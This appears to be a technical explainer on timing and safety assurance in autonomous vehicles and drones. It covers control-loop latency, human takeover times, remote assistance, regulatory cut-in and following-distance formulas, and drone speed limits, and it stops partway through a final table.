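# Safety assurance for autonomous vehicles and drones that react faster than people can

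## Control loops and what can go wrong with their timing

Self-driving vehicles and drones steer themselves by repeating a short cycle called a control loop. Sensors measure the surroundings and the machine's motion, a computer decides what to do, and the motors, brakes, steering or rotors carry out the decision. The loop repeats about ten to thirty times a second in a car's driving software and several hundred times a second in a small drone. A person needs from about a second to many seconds to notice a fault and take over, so the machine goes through tens or hundreds of cycles on its own before then.

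Safety assurance means making an autonomous vehicle or drone acceptably safe and showing with evidence, before people rely on it, that it is. If the machine reacts faster than people can, some of that evidence must cover timing. Software that always computes the right steering angle can still put a car in the wrong lane if the command reaches the wheels half a second after the bend begins.

### From a laser scan to the brakes of a car

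*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports timings from a full-size self-driving car. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, scans the street ten times a second and returns about 115,000 points per scan. Software first cleans up the points and then uses them for two jobs in parallel. Localization compares the scan with a stored map to find the car's position, while perception detects vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and tracks how they move. Planning uses both results to set a path and a speed, control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and actuation is the physical response of the wheels and brakes. Such a sequence of software tasks, from a sensor reading to an action, is called a cause-effect chain.

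The stages run at different rates. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes one configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which localization must finish within 20 ms. One timer starts perception every 100 ms and another starts control every 30 ms. Control therefore runs about three times for each perception update, and most of those runs use traffic data that an earlier run has already used.

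These periods are different from end-to-end latency, which is the time from a sensor reading to the physical action that depends on it. Because the stages work on successive scans at the same time, like stations on an assembly line, a system can deliver a decision every 100 ms while each decision rests on a scan half a second old. On their car, which also ran Autoware, He and Shi measured an average of 522 ms from sensor data to planning decision. Perception took 281 ms of this, planning 119 ms, preprocessing 91 ms and localization 31 ms. The total ranged from 320 ms to 1,418 ms, and one in a hundred decisions took more than 1,037 ms. Such variation in latency from one cycle to the next is called jitter. Yano and Azumi point out that computing time varies with the number of objects and the density of the point cloud, so a crowded junction is likely to slow the software just when there is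 most to react to.

He and Shi stopped timing before anything on the car moved. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) estimates that the last step, from command to steering movement, took roughly 270 ms in a remotely driven test vehicle. The team calculated this by subtracting the parts it could measure from a total of 306 ms, and the figure includes the steering controller's delay as well as the mechanical delay.

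### From a gyroscope to the rotors of a drone

A hovering multicopter tips over unless something keeps correcting it, so its fastest control loop only stabilizes it. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, an estimator combines sensor readings to estimate the drone's position, velocity and attitude (its orientation). Controllers compare that estimate with a target and output a correction. A mixer then translates a command such as "turn right" into a separate command for each motor.

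The controllers are nested, as PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show. The position controller outputs a desired velocity. The velocity controller turns this into a desired acceleration, which the software converts to a thrust and an attitude. The attitude controller outputs a desired rate of rotation, and the innermost controller compares that rate with the gyroscope signal and drives the motors through the mixer. When a gust tilts the drone, the innermost loop responds within milliseconds. The outer loops respond only as the drone begins to drift, and navigation, which determines where the drone should go next, runs even more slowly.

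Slides by the PX4 developers Grob and Bresciani give default rates of 800 hertz (one cycle every 1.25 ms) for the innermost loop and 100 hertz for the estimator. *Controllers in the Crazyflie*, Bitcraze's manual page for a palm-sized drone, lists 500 hertz for rotation rate and attitude and 100 hertz for position and velocity.

At these rates, a single millisecond can change how well a drone flies, according to PX4's *MC Filter Tuning & Control Latency*. On some boards, plugging the motors into one set of pins instead of another adds about 5.4 ms of delay. The filters that remove vibration noise from the gyroscope signal also delay it, by about 8 ms at a cutoff frequency of 30 hertz and 1.9 ms at 120 hertz. A drone rolling at 200 degrees per second turns 1.6 degrees in 8 ms, so its controller responds to a tilt reading that is 1.6 degrees out of date. If the controller corrects hard, it keeps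 pushing after the drone is level, so the drone swings past level and the next correction overshoots the other way. With a shorter delay, the controller can make stronger corrections before this swinging starts.

### Late, stale, missing and mismatched results

A result that arrives after its deadline is late, even if its content is correct. Suppose a camera image shows a pedestrian standing at the kerb and the software correctly decides to drive on. If the command takes effect 300 ms later, the pedestrian may have stepped into the road, making the decision wrong by then. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, express the mismatch between image and action as two products. With a latency L, a car at speed v has moved vL by the time the command takes effect, and a car turning at a rate ω has rotated by ωL.

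Simulation can show the effect of delayed commands, because an experimenter can delay a driving network's commands without changing the network. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWIFT* over 220 simulated routes, three times each. The car kept its previous throttle, brake and steering settings until each new command arrived. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions.

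| Added delay | Driving score (out of 100) | Routes completed successfully (of 660) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.3 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 6 |

Weng and Yun found a sharper drop in performance with a smaller network that drives from a single camera. It completed at least 92% of its runs at delays up to 100 ms. Collisions jumped at 150 ms, and at 200 ms it completed at most 8% of runs and collided in 83% or more. Each setting had only twelve runs. In both experiments, longer delays also lengthened the interval between decisions, so the figures show the combined effect of deciding later and less often. Performance collapsed at very different delays in the two experiments, so a threshold measured on one system may not hold for another.

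A result is stale if the software keeps using it after the world has changed, even if it arrived on time. Queues are a common cause. *End-To-End Timing Analysis in ROS2* (Teper, Günzel and colleagues, 2022) describes how ROS 2, the robot software framework on which Autoware runs, stores incoming messages in a buffer and processes the oldest first. On He and Shi's car, the lidar delivered close to ten scans a second and localization processed 7.5. With a long buffer, ten scans would be waiting after four seconds, and the scan being processed would be a second old. A buffer with room for one scan avoids the backlog by discarding a quarter of the scans. He and Shi's message system overwrites old data with new because they judged that a fast-moving car needs fresh data more than complete data.

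Old data need not be dangerous if the design allows for their age. Wang and colleagues built a system with a large network that takes almost a second to interpret the scene and a small one that makes each driving decision in about 110 ms. The small network uses the current camera images together with the large network's output, which is 1.0 to 1.9 seconds old by then. In a test on recorded scenes, the current images mattered more when that output was older. With output 1.5 seconds old, the planning score was 90.9 with the current images and 87.8 without them. With output zero seconds old, removing the current images lowered the score by only 0.1 points.

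Results can also fail to arrive at all, because a sensor drops a frame, a program crashes or a full buffer loses a message. The effect depends on whether the receiving task runs on a timer or when a message arrives, a distinction made by Teper and colleagues. A message-triggered task stops when its messages do, and the chain after it produces no output, which a monitor can detect. A task on a timer keeps using the last data it received, so commands continue at their usual rate but are based on increasingly old data.

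Mismatched results are readings from different moments that the software combines as if they were simultaneous. If a car is turning at 20 degrees per second and its software pairs a new camera detection with a heading estimate that is 100 ms old, the heading is off by 2 degrees. This places a cyclist 50 m ahead about 1.7 m to one side of the true position, or half a lane, even though each input was accurate when it was measured. ROS 2 software can timestamp every reading and combine only those whose timestamps match, exactly or within a tolerance, which prevents such errors as long as the timestamps are right.

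Inaccurate timestamps destabilised NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, on its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, as its chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. Motion sensors fed a control loop that ran 500 times a second, and a camera taking 30 pictures of the ground a second was used to correct the drift that builds up in such sensors. For each picture, the software read the timestamp, predicted where ground features should appear at that moment, and used the difference to adjust its estimate of position, velocity and attitude. About 54 seconds into the flight, one picture was lost, and every later picture carried an inaccurate timestamp. The software then compared intact pictures with predictions for the wrong moment and kept correcting errors that did not exist. Ingenuity began to swing back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees.

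### Who has to respond, and what a safe response is

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the usual scale of driving automation, from level 0 (none) to level 5. The level determines who must act when something fails, including when the fault is one of timing. At levels 1 and 2 the driver watches the road throughout and has to step in without prompting. At level 3 an automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, performs the whole driving task while active but may signal a person in the driver's seat to take over. At level 4 the ADS has to bring the car to safety without help. It drives only within its operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds for which its makers designed it. Level 5 has no such limits.

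At every level of automation, the machine has to handle the first few tenths of a second after a fault, because no driver reacts that fast. A remote pilot can order a drone to return or land, but no person can do the work of a control loop that corrects the motors 500 times a second.

A machine that enters a safe state after a fault is fail-safe, and one that keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced ability, is fail-operational. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that publications on automated driving, and largely the automotive safety standards too, used such terms without defining them. Its taxonomy makes "fail-degraded" a separate category, which looser usage includes in fail-operational.

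A car can usually be fail-safe because it is often safe once it stops, though not in a motorway lane or on a level crossing. But it needs working parts to stop. Braking from 20 m/s (72 km/h) at 5 m/s² takes four seconds, or more than 130 cycles of a 30 ms control loop, and the car has to stay in its lane throughout. Even a fail-safe car therefore needs a small fail-operational system that lasts those few seconds. In the Autoware configuration, both the main computer and a second one hold duplicates of the software for the emergency stop, which is the car's minimal-risk manoeuvre. The duplicates steer by dead reckoning, working out the car's position from its own measured motion. Yano and Azumi argue that this fallback has to keep running when the normal functions are failing.

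An aircraft can't pull over and stop when something fails, as a car can. A multicopter that cuts its motors falls about 5 m in the first second and 20 m in two. A fixed-wing drone can glide without power, but it still needs working control surfaces. Stabilization therefore has to be fail-operational until touchdown, and the aircraft has to keep flying through a timing fault. Ingenuity did so partly because its designers had given the control system enough margin to stay stable despite considerable errors, including errors in timing. They had also programmed it to ignore the camera during the final part of the descent, to keep the motion estimate smooth for landing. Once the helicopter was no longer using the mistimed pictures, it stopped swinging, levelled out and landed within about 5 m of its target.

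## How long people take to respond, in the seat or at a distance

A person can prevent a fault from doing harm only if their response takes effect first. An attentive driver starts to brake about a second after danger appears. A driver who has been doing something else takes two to three seconds on average, and some take more than ten. A remote adviser usually needs several seconds. None of them can reliably stop a fault that does harm within one second, but all can help with slower problems.

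### An attentive driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. These systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help testers decide which collisions are preventable, an annex describes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how the simpler model responds when a car in the next lane cuts in. The modelled driver ignores the other car while it stays within 0.375 m of the centre of its lane. Once it drifts further, the driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to begin braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 s, and braking takes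 a further 0.6 s to reach its full strength of 7.6 m/s². Braking therefore begins at least 1.15 s after the car drifts past the limit and reaches full strength after at least 1.75 s. A control loop that runs every 30 ms completes 38 cycles in that first 1.15 s. The other model brakes earlier and more gently, in proportion to the risk.

People can respond a little faster when they know what to expect. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, mention an experiment in which participants took 0.87 s on average to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often offers no such obvious moment to start timing, because a driver gathers evidence gradually that another car is doing something unexpected. The simpler UN model starts timing when the other car has moved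 a fixed distance sideways.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They reconstructed each cut-in, replaced the human driver with each model and compared the results.

| Response compared with the human driver | Simpler model | Graded-braking model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no collision | 24 | 10 |
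| Braked later and collided | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

The researchers concluded that the simpler model is less competent than the driver it is meant to represent, and that the graded model is too careful. The sample somewhat favours the human drivers, since all 38 had avoided a collision and it excluded distracted drivers. But drivers like these are probably the right comparison for the models in a regulation that requires competent and careful driving.

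The choice of driver model matters because a model that reacts too slowly can make a collision seem acceptable when a good driver would have avoided it. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that results also depend on the test criteria and on how testers describe each traffic situation in numbers. The regulation partly guards against a slow model by also requiring the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

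### A driver who has been doing something else

At level 3 a driver may look away from the road until the car asks for help. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, including some of level 2 systems, of how long drivers then take to steer, brake or press a button. The studies had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 average times, one for each experimental condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 s, with a standard deviation of 1.45 s and a range from 0.69 s to 19.79 s.

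The team also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which shows what lengthens the response.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Warning by sight only, not by sound | +1.41 s* |
| Longer time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s* |
| First takeover, compared with the second | +1.00 s |
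| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s* |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time, so the overall mean partly reflects people who saw no need to hurry. They may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. In urgent conditions, where a collision was at most 8 s away or participants were told to react as fast as possible, the mean fell to 2.25 s.

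Nearly all the experiments took place in driving simulators, and the times could be too long or too short. People may respond more slowly to simulated danger than to real danger. But many participants had practised, and the averages leave out anyone who never responded, which could make the times too short. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and highlighted 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The average was 1.14 s overall and ranged from 0.83 s to 3.10 s by manufacturer. The overall average is much shorter than the simulator results, but the drivers and situations also differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the simulator alone.

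Averages are a poor basis for a safety limit because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers watching a video took 2.23 s on average to respond to an urgent audible warning, with a standard deviation of 1.27 s. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for response times, one driver in twenty would need more than 4.6 s and one in a hundred more than 6.6 s. Zhang and colleagues warn that even rarer cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, may be the ones that cause accidents, and that one cannot tell from their averages how much time is safe.

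### Hands on the wheel and control of the car

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some measure the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Liang and colleagues measure the time until the first deliberate input, which studies usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. They prefer this definition because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations. Reaching for the wheel may be largely a reflex, and a driver can do it before understanding what is happening on the road.

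A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because a quick and deliberate input can still be the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a demanding mental task.

In recordings from ordinary roads, danger often kept growing after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with level 2 assistance. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 s after the switch-off.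 These drivers were responsible for watching the road throughout, and most who braked or steered had begun before the assistance switched off.

The mathematics of closing explains why a first touch of the brake is not enough. Let *s* be the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the amount by which the car decelerates harder than the vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou give the rate at which the time to collision changes as:

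d(TTC)/dt = −1 + *sb*/*c*²

The time to collision keeps falling until *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. With a gap *s* of 30 m and a closing speed *c* of 10 m/s, the car must decelerate 3.3 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead before the time to collision stops falling. The driver's foot and the brakes both need time to produce braking that firm. The 1.2 s is not a reaction time, because the recordings do not show how much of it comes from the driver, the brakes or the behaviour of the vehicle ahead.

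### Driving or advising from a distance

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a network while watching video from the vehicle. In remote advice, which companies call remote assistance, the ADS keeps driving and a person responds to its queries or suggests a path. Delay matters far more in remote driving because the person is part of the control loop.

The sum below estimates how long a remote driver would take to respond to a sudden hazard. Its figures come from different systems because no operator has published a full set.

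| Step | Time | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 150 ms | Waymo's median network delay from US centres |
| Operator perceives the risk and starts to act | 1,150 ms | Simpler UN driver model |
| Command reaches the vehicle | 150 ms | Waymo's median network delay |
| Steering moves | 270 ms | Estimate for the remotely driven test vehicle described earlier |
| **Total** | **1,720 ms** | |

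The camera, video compression and screen add more delay if the network figure leaves them out. The operator accounts for two-thirds of the total, so a network with no delay would still leave 1.42 s. The total also assumes that the operator is already watching this vehicle.

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only offer information and advice. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, Motional and May Mobility also said that their staff do not drive vehicles remotely. Tesla said that, as a last resort, its staff may take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

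The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compiled the delays from these replies and from later correspondence.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | – |
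| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

A dash marks a figure missing from the compilation. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer. Markey's original letter to the companies cites research in which a 300 ms delay reduced remote driving performance. His office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice.

The companies argue that such a limit matters less because the vehicle avoids collisions without waiting for advice. Waymo puts the average time from a request to an answer at "a matter of seconds", including the time a person needs to study the scene. The ADS drives throughout, resolves most requests before anyone answers and can reject advice that looks unsafe. But a car can check a suggested path for obstacles and still rely on a person's mistaken reading of the scene. Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety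 Board investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

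Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a person's confirmation that it is safe to go. On the day of a power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and directed the cars to pull over so that it could return them to their depots in groups. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

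Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 30 people each need 20 seconds per request, so they can answer 90 a minute. If 120 requests arrive every minute, 300 are waiting after ten minutes, and a car that requests help then waits more than three minutes. A network delay of 150 or 250 ms makes no practical difference to that wait. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That ratio can work when cars request help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them request it at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that no company disclosed how often its staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate the spare capacity.

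Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and raised the possibility that robotaxis could lose contact with remote staff in a disaster. In its own account, Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention lost connections. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, says some robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is hard if remote staff deal with each car separately. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake.

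### Drone pilots and the command link

A drone's stabilizing loop runs on board, so the drone can stay level when the command link from its pilot fails. Losing the link is dangerous when the pilot has to make a decision at that moment, for example because people have walked onto the landing site.

When the link is lost, the pilot's reaction time doesn't matter because no command can reach the drone. The drone cannot immediately tell a lost link from a late message, so it has to wait a set time before starting a procedure stored on board, such as returning or landing. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so the pilots of the Ingenuity helicopter could not have helped during its 2021 timing fault even with a perfect link.

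When one pilot supervises many drones, a drone may have to wait for help, as in the San Francisco queue. Suppose one pilot oversees 20 drones, and each needs 30 seconds of attention once an hour at a random time. The pilot is busy for ten minutes in every hour, so about one call in six arrives while the pilot is helping another drone. If a sudden storm makes all 20 call at once, the last waits nine and a half minutes. A fault in the ground station could also cut all 20 links at once. Each drone must therefore be able to stay safe without the pilot, including when the others need help too.

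### Problems that leave time for a person

People are still useful as a backup for the many problems that develop slowly or leave the vehicle safely stopped while someone thinks. Aurora cites an unusual road closure as a situation that benefits from human judgment. Motional describes a car that stops at a congested pick-up area and proposes a plan, which a remote worker can approve or replace with two lane changes around the blockage. People may also notice something strange that the software has no category for.

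Vehicles can need less remote help as their software improves. According to Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. These are shares of all interactions, so they do not show how often its cars request help.

A driver in the seat can also do well with enough warning. A motorway exit may be on the planned route from the start of the journey, and the car may detect a slowly overheating component minutes before it fails. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise judged less than 7 s too short for a fully distracted driver and about 10 s adequate. To give drivers more time, Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors over new kinds of warning that might save a fraction of a second. However, Liang and colleagues found that very early requests to take over can seem like false alarms, which drivers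 may ignore. They propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in the particular situation and add a margin.

Such a prediction can be wrong, so the car must still be able to respond without the driver. Under UN Regulation No. 157, if the driver does not take over during the transition period, the system must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

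## How delay becomes lost distance

A car or drone keeps moving while its software decides what to do, so the longer the decision takes, the further the vehicle travels before it responds. At 60 km/h a car covers 1.7 m in a tenth of a second. Whether that distance matters depends on how much room the vehicle has and how hard it can brake or swerve.

### Stopping distance

Suppose a car travels at speed *v* and its brakes start to act after a delay *L*. It covers a distance *vL* before it slows at all. If it then decelerates at a constant rate *b*, it stops after *v*/*b* seconds. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so the braking itself takes a distance of *v*²/(2*b*). The total stopping distance is:

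*d* = *vL* + *v*²/(2*b*)

Doubling the speed doubles the distance lost to delay and quadruples the braking distance.

Brakes need time to reach full force. If the deceleration builds up steadily over a time τ, the car stops almost exactly where it would have stopped if full braking had begun τ/2 later. Take a car at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) that needs 0.1 s to start braking and another 0.3 s to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s². It loses 1.7 m before braking starts and 2.5 m while the force builds up. Full braking from 60 km/h takes another 23.1 m, so the car stops in 27.3 m.

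Any extra delay shifts the whole manoeuvre further along the road. With an extra 0.4 s, the car begins to brake 6.7 m later and is still moving at 32 km/h when it reaches the point where it would otherwise have stopped. In general, its speed at that point is √(2*bv*Δ*L*), where Δ*L* is the extra delay.

| Extra delay | Extra distance | Speed at the original stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.8 m | 11 km/h |
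| 0.1 s | 1.7 m | 16 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 3.3 m | 23 km/h |
| 0.4 s | 6.7 m | 32 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 16.7 m | 51 km/h |

Impact speed rises with the square root of the delay, so the first tenth of a second adds as much speed as the next three tenths together. Even a small delay can therefore turn a near miss into a collision that injures a pedestrian.

### When another car cuts in

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which it has since amended, applies the same arithmetic to fully automated vehicles. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is at least:

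TTC = *v*<sub>rel</sub>/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the closing speed, β is the deceleration (6 m/s²), ρ is the time to start emergency braking (0.1 s) and τ is the time to reach full braking (0.3 s). The formula is the stopping distance divided by the speed. It uses the closing speed because the automated vehicle only has to slow to the speed of the vehicle ahead. The measurement starts when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm inside the lane.

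The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157, uses the same braking term but adds a single allowance of 0.35 s instead of the EU's 0.25 s.

| Closing speed | EU rule | UN rule | EU rule, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.58 s | 0.74 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.04 s | 1.90 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 1.74 s | 3.63 s |

A lower figure is stricter because the vehicle must handle closer cut-ins. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the EU rule requires the vehicle to avoid hitting a car that cuts in 27.3 m ahead, while the UN rule requires this at 29.0 m.

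Software like that on He and Shi's car, which took 522 ms on average to get from sensor data to a decision, could meet an allowance of 0.1 s only by predicting the cut-in. To brake 0.1 s after the cut-in, the car would have to use a scan from about 0.4 s before it. Both rules apply only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before the cut-in, so at the time of that scan the other vehicle might have been in view for only 0.3 s. The software would have to base its prediction on the start of that vehicle's sideways drift.

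For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the EU rule assumes a much gentler deceleration of 2.4 m/s², presumably because hard braking could throw people off their feet. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, this raises the required distance to 60.5 m. Faster software would help little, since eliminating the delay would save only 2.7 m. If a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, however, the rule assumes 6 m/s² even with passengers standing.

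When an automated vehicle turns into or across traffic that has priority, the EU regulation requires it to assume that approaching drivers need 1.5 s to react, fifteen times the 0.1 s allowed for the vehicle itself.

### A safe gap behind another car

A car can also allow for delay in advance by keeping its distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) while working at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. RSS translates the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. Its rule for following another car defines the smallest safe gap as:

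*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*<sub>r</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>f</sub>)

The rear car travels at *v*<sub>r</sub> and the front car at *v*<sub>f</sub>. The rule assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at *b*<sub>f</sub>, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for. During its response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b*<sub>r</sub> or harder. If the calculated gap is negative, the safe gap is zero.

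The response time ρ adds to the rear car's stopping distance in three ways. The car covers *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ at its original speed and ½*a*ρ² more because it may be speeding up. It then starts braking from a higher speed, *v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ, which lengthens its braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 60 km/h, with *a* = 2 m/s², *b*<sub>r</sub> = 6 m/s² and *b*<sub>f</sub> = 8 m/s². The safe gap is 8.0 m for a response time of 0.1 s, 17.2 m for 0.5 s and 29.3 m for 1 s. Each extra tenth of a second adds about 2.3 m, compared with 1.7 m for a car that holds a steady speed while it responds. UN Regulation No. 157 sets a minimum gap of 26.7 m at this speed, which under the same assumptions leaves the car about 0.9 s to respond.

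Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the car in front if their assumptions hold. The proof works by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and no collision can happen until the gap becomes unsafe. At that moment the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A safe gap is defined to leave enough room for this, so the same argument then applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion.

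The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than *b*<sub>f</sub>, and the rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. Assuming unlimited braking would remove that risk, but the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. In the example with a 0.5 s response, this assumption would double the gap to 34.6 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set these values, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

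The guarantee also fails if the car takes longer than ρ to respond. Some decisions take far longer than average, as they did on He and Shi's car, so ρ has to be an upper bound on the delay.

### The same delay in different scenes

Even an upper bound does not show how dangerous a particular delay is. In *Safety Score*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this with the self-driving company Pony.ai, whose level 4 cars recorded 200 hours and 2,000 miles (about 3,200 km) of driving over three months. For every frame of sensor data, the team logged how long each piece of software took, the total response time and the car's motion.

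The longest processing times typically occurred in heavy traffic or during near-accidents. A program that filtered noise from the lidar data had a low median time but a high maximum, so anyone looking only at the median would have concluded that the program hardly mattered. Delays also accumulated, because the lidar produced a scan every 100 ms. Once processing took longer than that, each late scan held up the next, and the total response time rose much more steeply.

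Zhao and colleagues argue that averages, percentiles, maximum times and counts of missed deadlines are poor guides to safety, because the time available depends on the scene. They use RSS to calculate a response window, the longest response time for which the current gap is still safe. With the values in the example above, a car 26.7 m behind another at 60 km/h has a window of about 0.9 s. At 15 m, the window is 0.4 s. A response time of 0.5 s is therefore safe at 26.7 m but too long at 15 m, even though any latency statistic would be the same in both cases.

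Their safety score compares the response time *t* with the window θ:

score = *k*[*A*(θ² − *t*²) + *B*(θ − *t*)]

*A* and *B* depend on speed, acceleration and braking. The weight *k* is larger when the response is too late, because the team found that most emergencies happened then and that responding even faster within the window brought little benefit. In one example, the penalty weight is twice the reward weight.

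The team then simulated different ways of dividing the software between the car's two types of processor. The best arrangement depended on whether the team used the safety score, average latency, maximum latency, or 95th- or 99th-percentile latency, though the two percentiles gave similar results. The choice of measure therefore affects the design, but the simulations do not show that the arrangement with the best safety score would have the fewest crashes, because the team judged the arrangements by the score itself and users choose its weights. The argument for a window that changes with the scene is stronger than the evidence for this particular score.

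### How fast a drone can safely fly

A drone flying among obstacles has a similar window, set by how far ahead it can see. If it must be able to stop within its sensing range *s*, the stopping-distance formula gives its highest safe speed:

*v* = *b*(√(*L*² + 2*s*/*b*) − *L*)

A vehicle that can sense obstacles 10 m away and brake at 10 m/s² can stop within that distance from a speed of at most 13.2 m/s if its reaction delay is 0.1 s, or 11.5 m/s if the delay is 0.3 s.

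A drone can also dodge without slowing down. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, analysed a robot that flies towards its destination as fast as possible and swerves around stationary obstacles. They showed how the longest tolerable delay depends on the robot's speed, its sensing range and the greatest acceleration it can produce. A simplified calculation illustrates the relationship. To move sideways by a distance *r* at acceleration *a*, a drone needs √(2*r*/*a*) seconds, and it reaches the obstacle after *s*/*v* seconds. Its speed limit is therefore:

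*v* = *s*/(*L* + √(2*r*/*a*))

The table applies both formulas to a sensing range of 10 m and an acceleration of 10 m/s², with a sideways dodge of 0.5 m.

| Delay | Top speed if the drone must stop | Top speed if it can dodge |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 ms | 14.1 m/s | 31.3 m/s |
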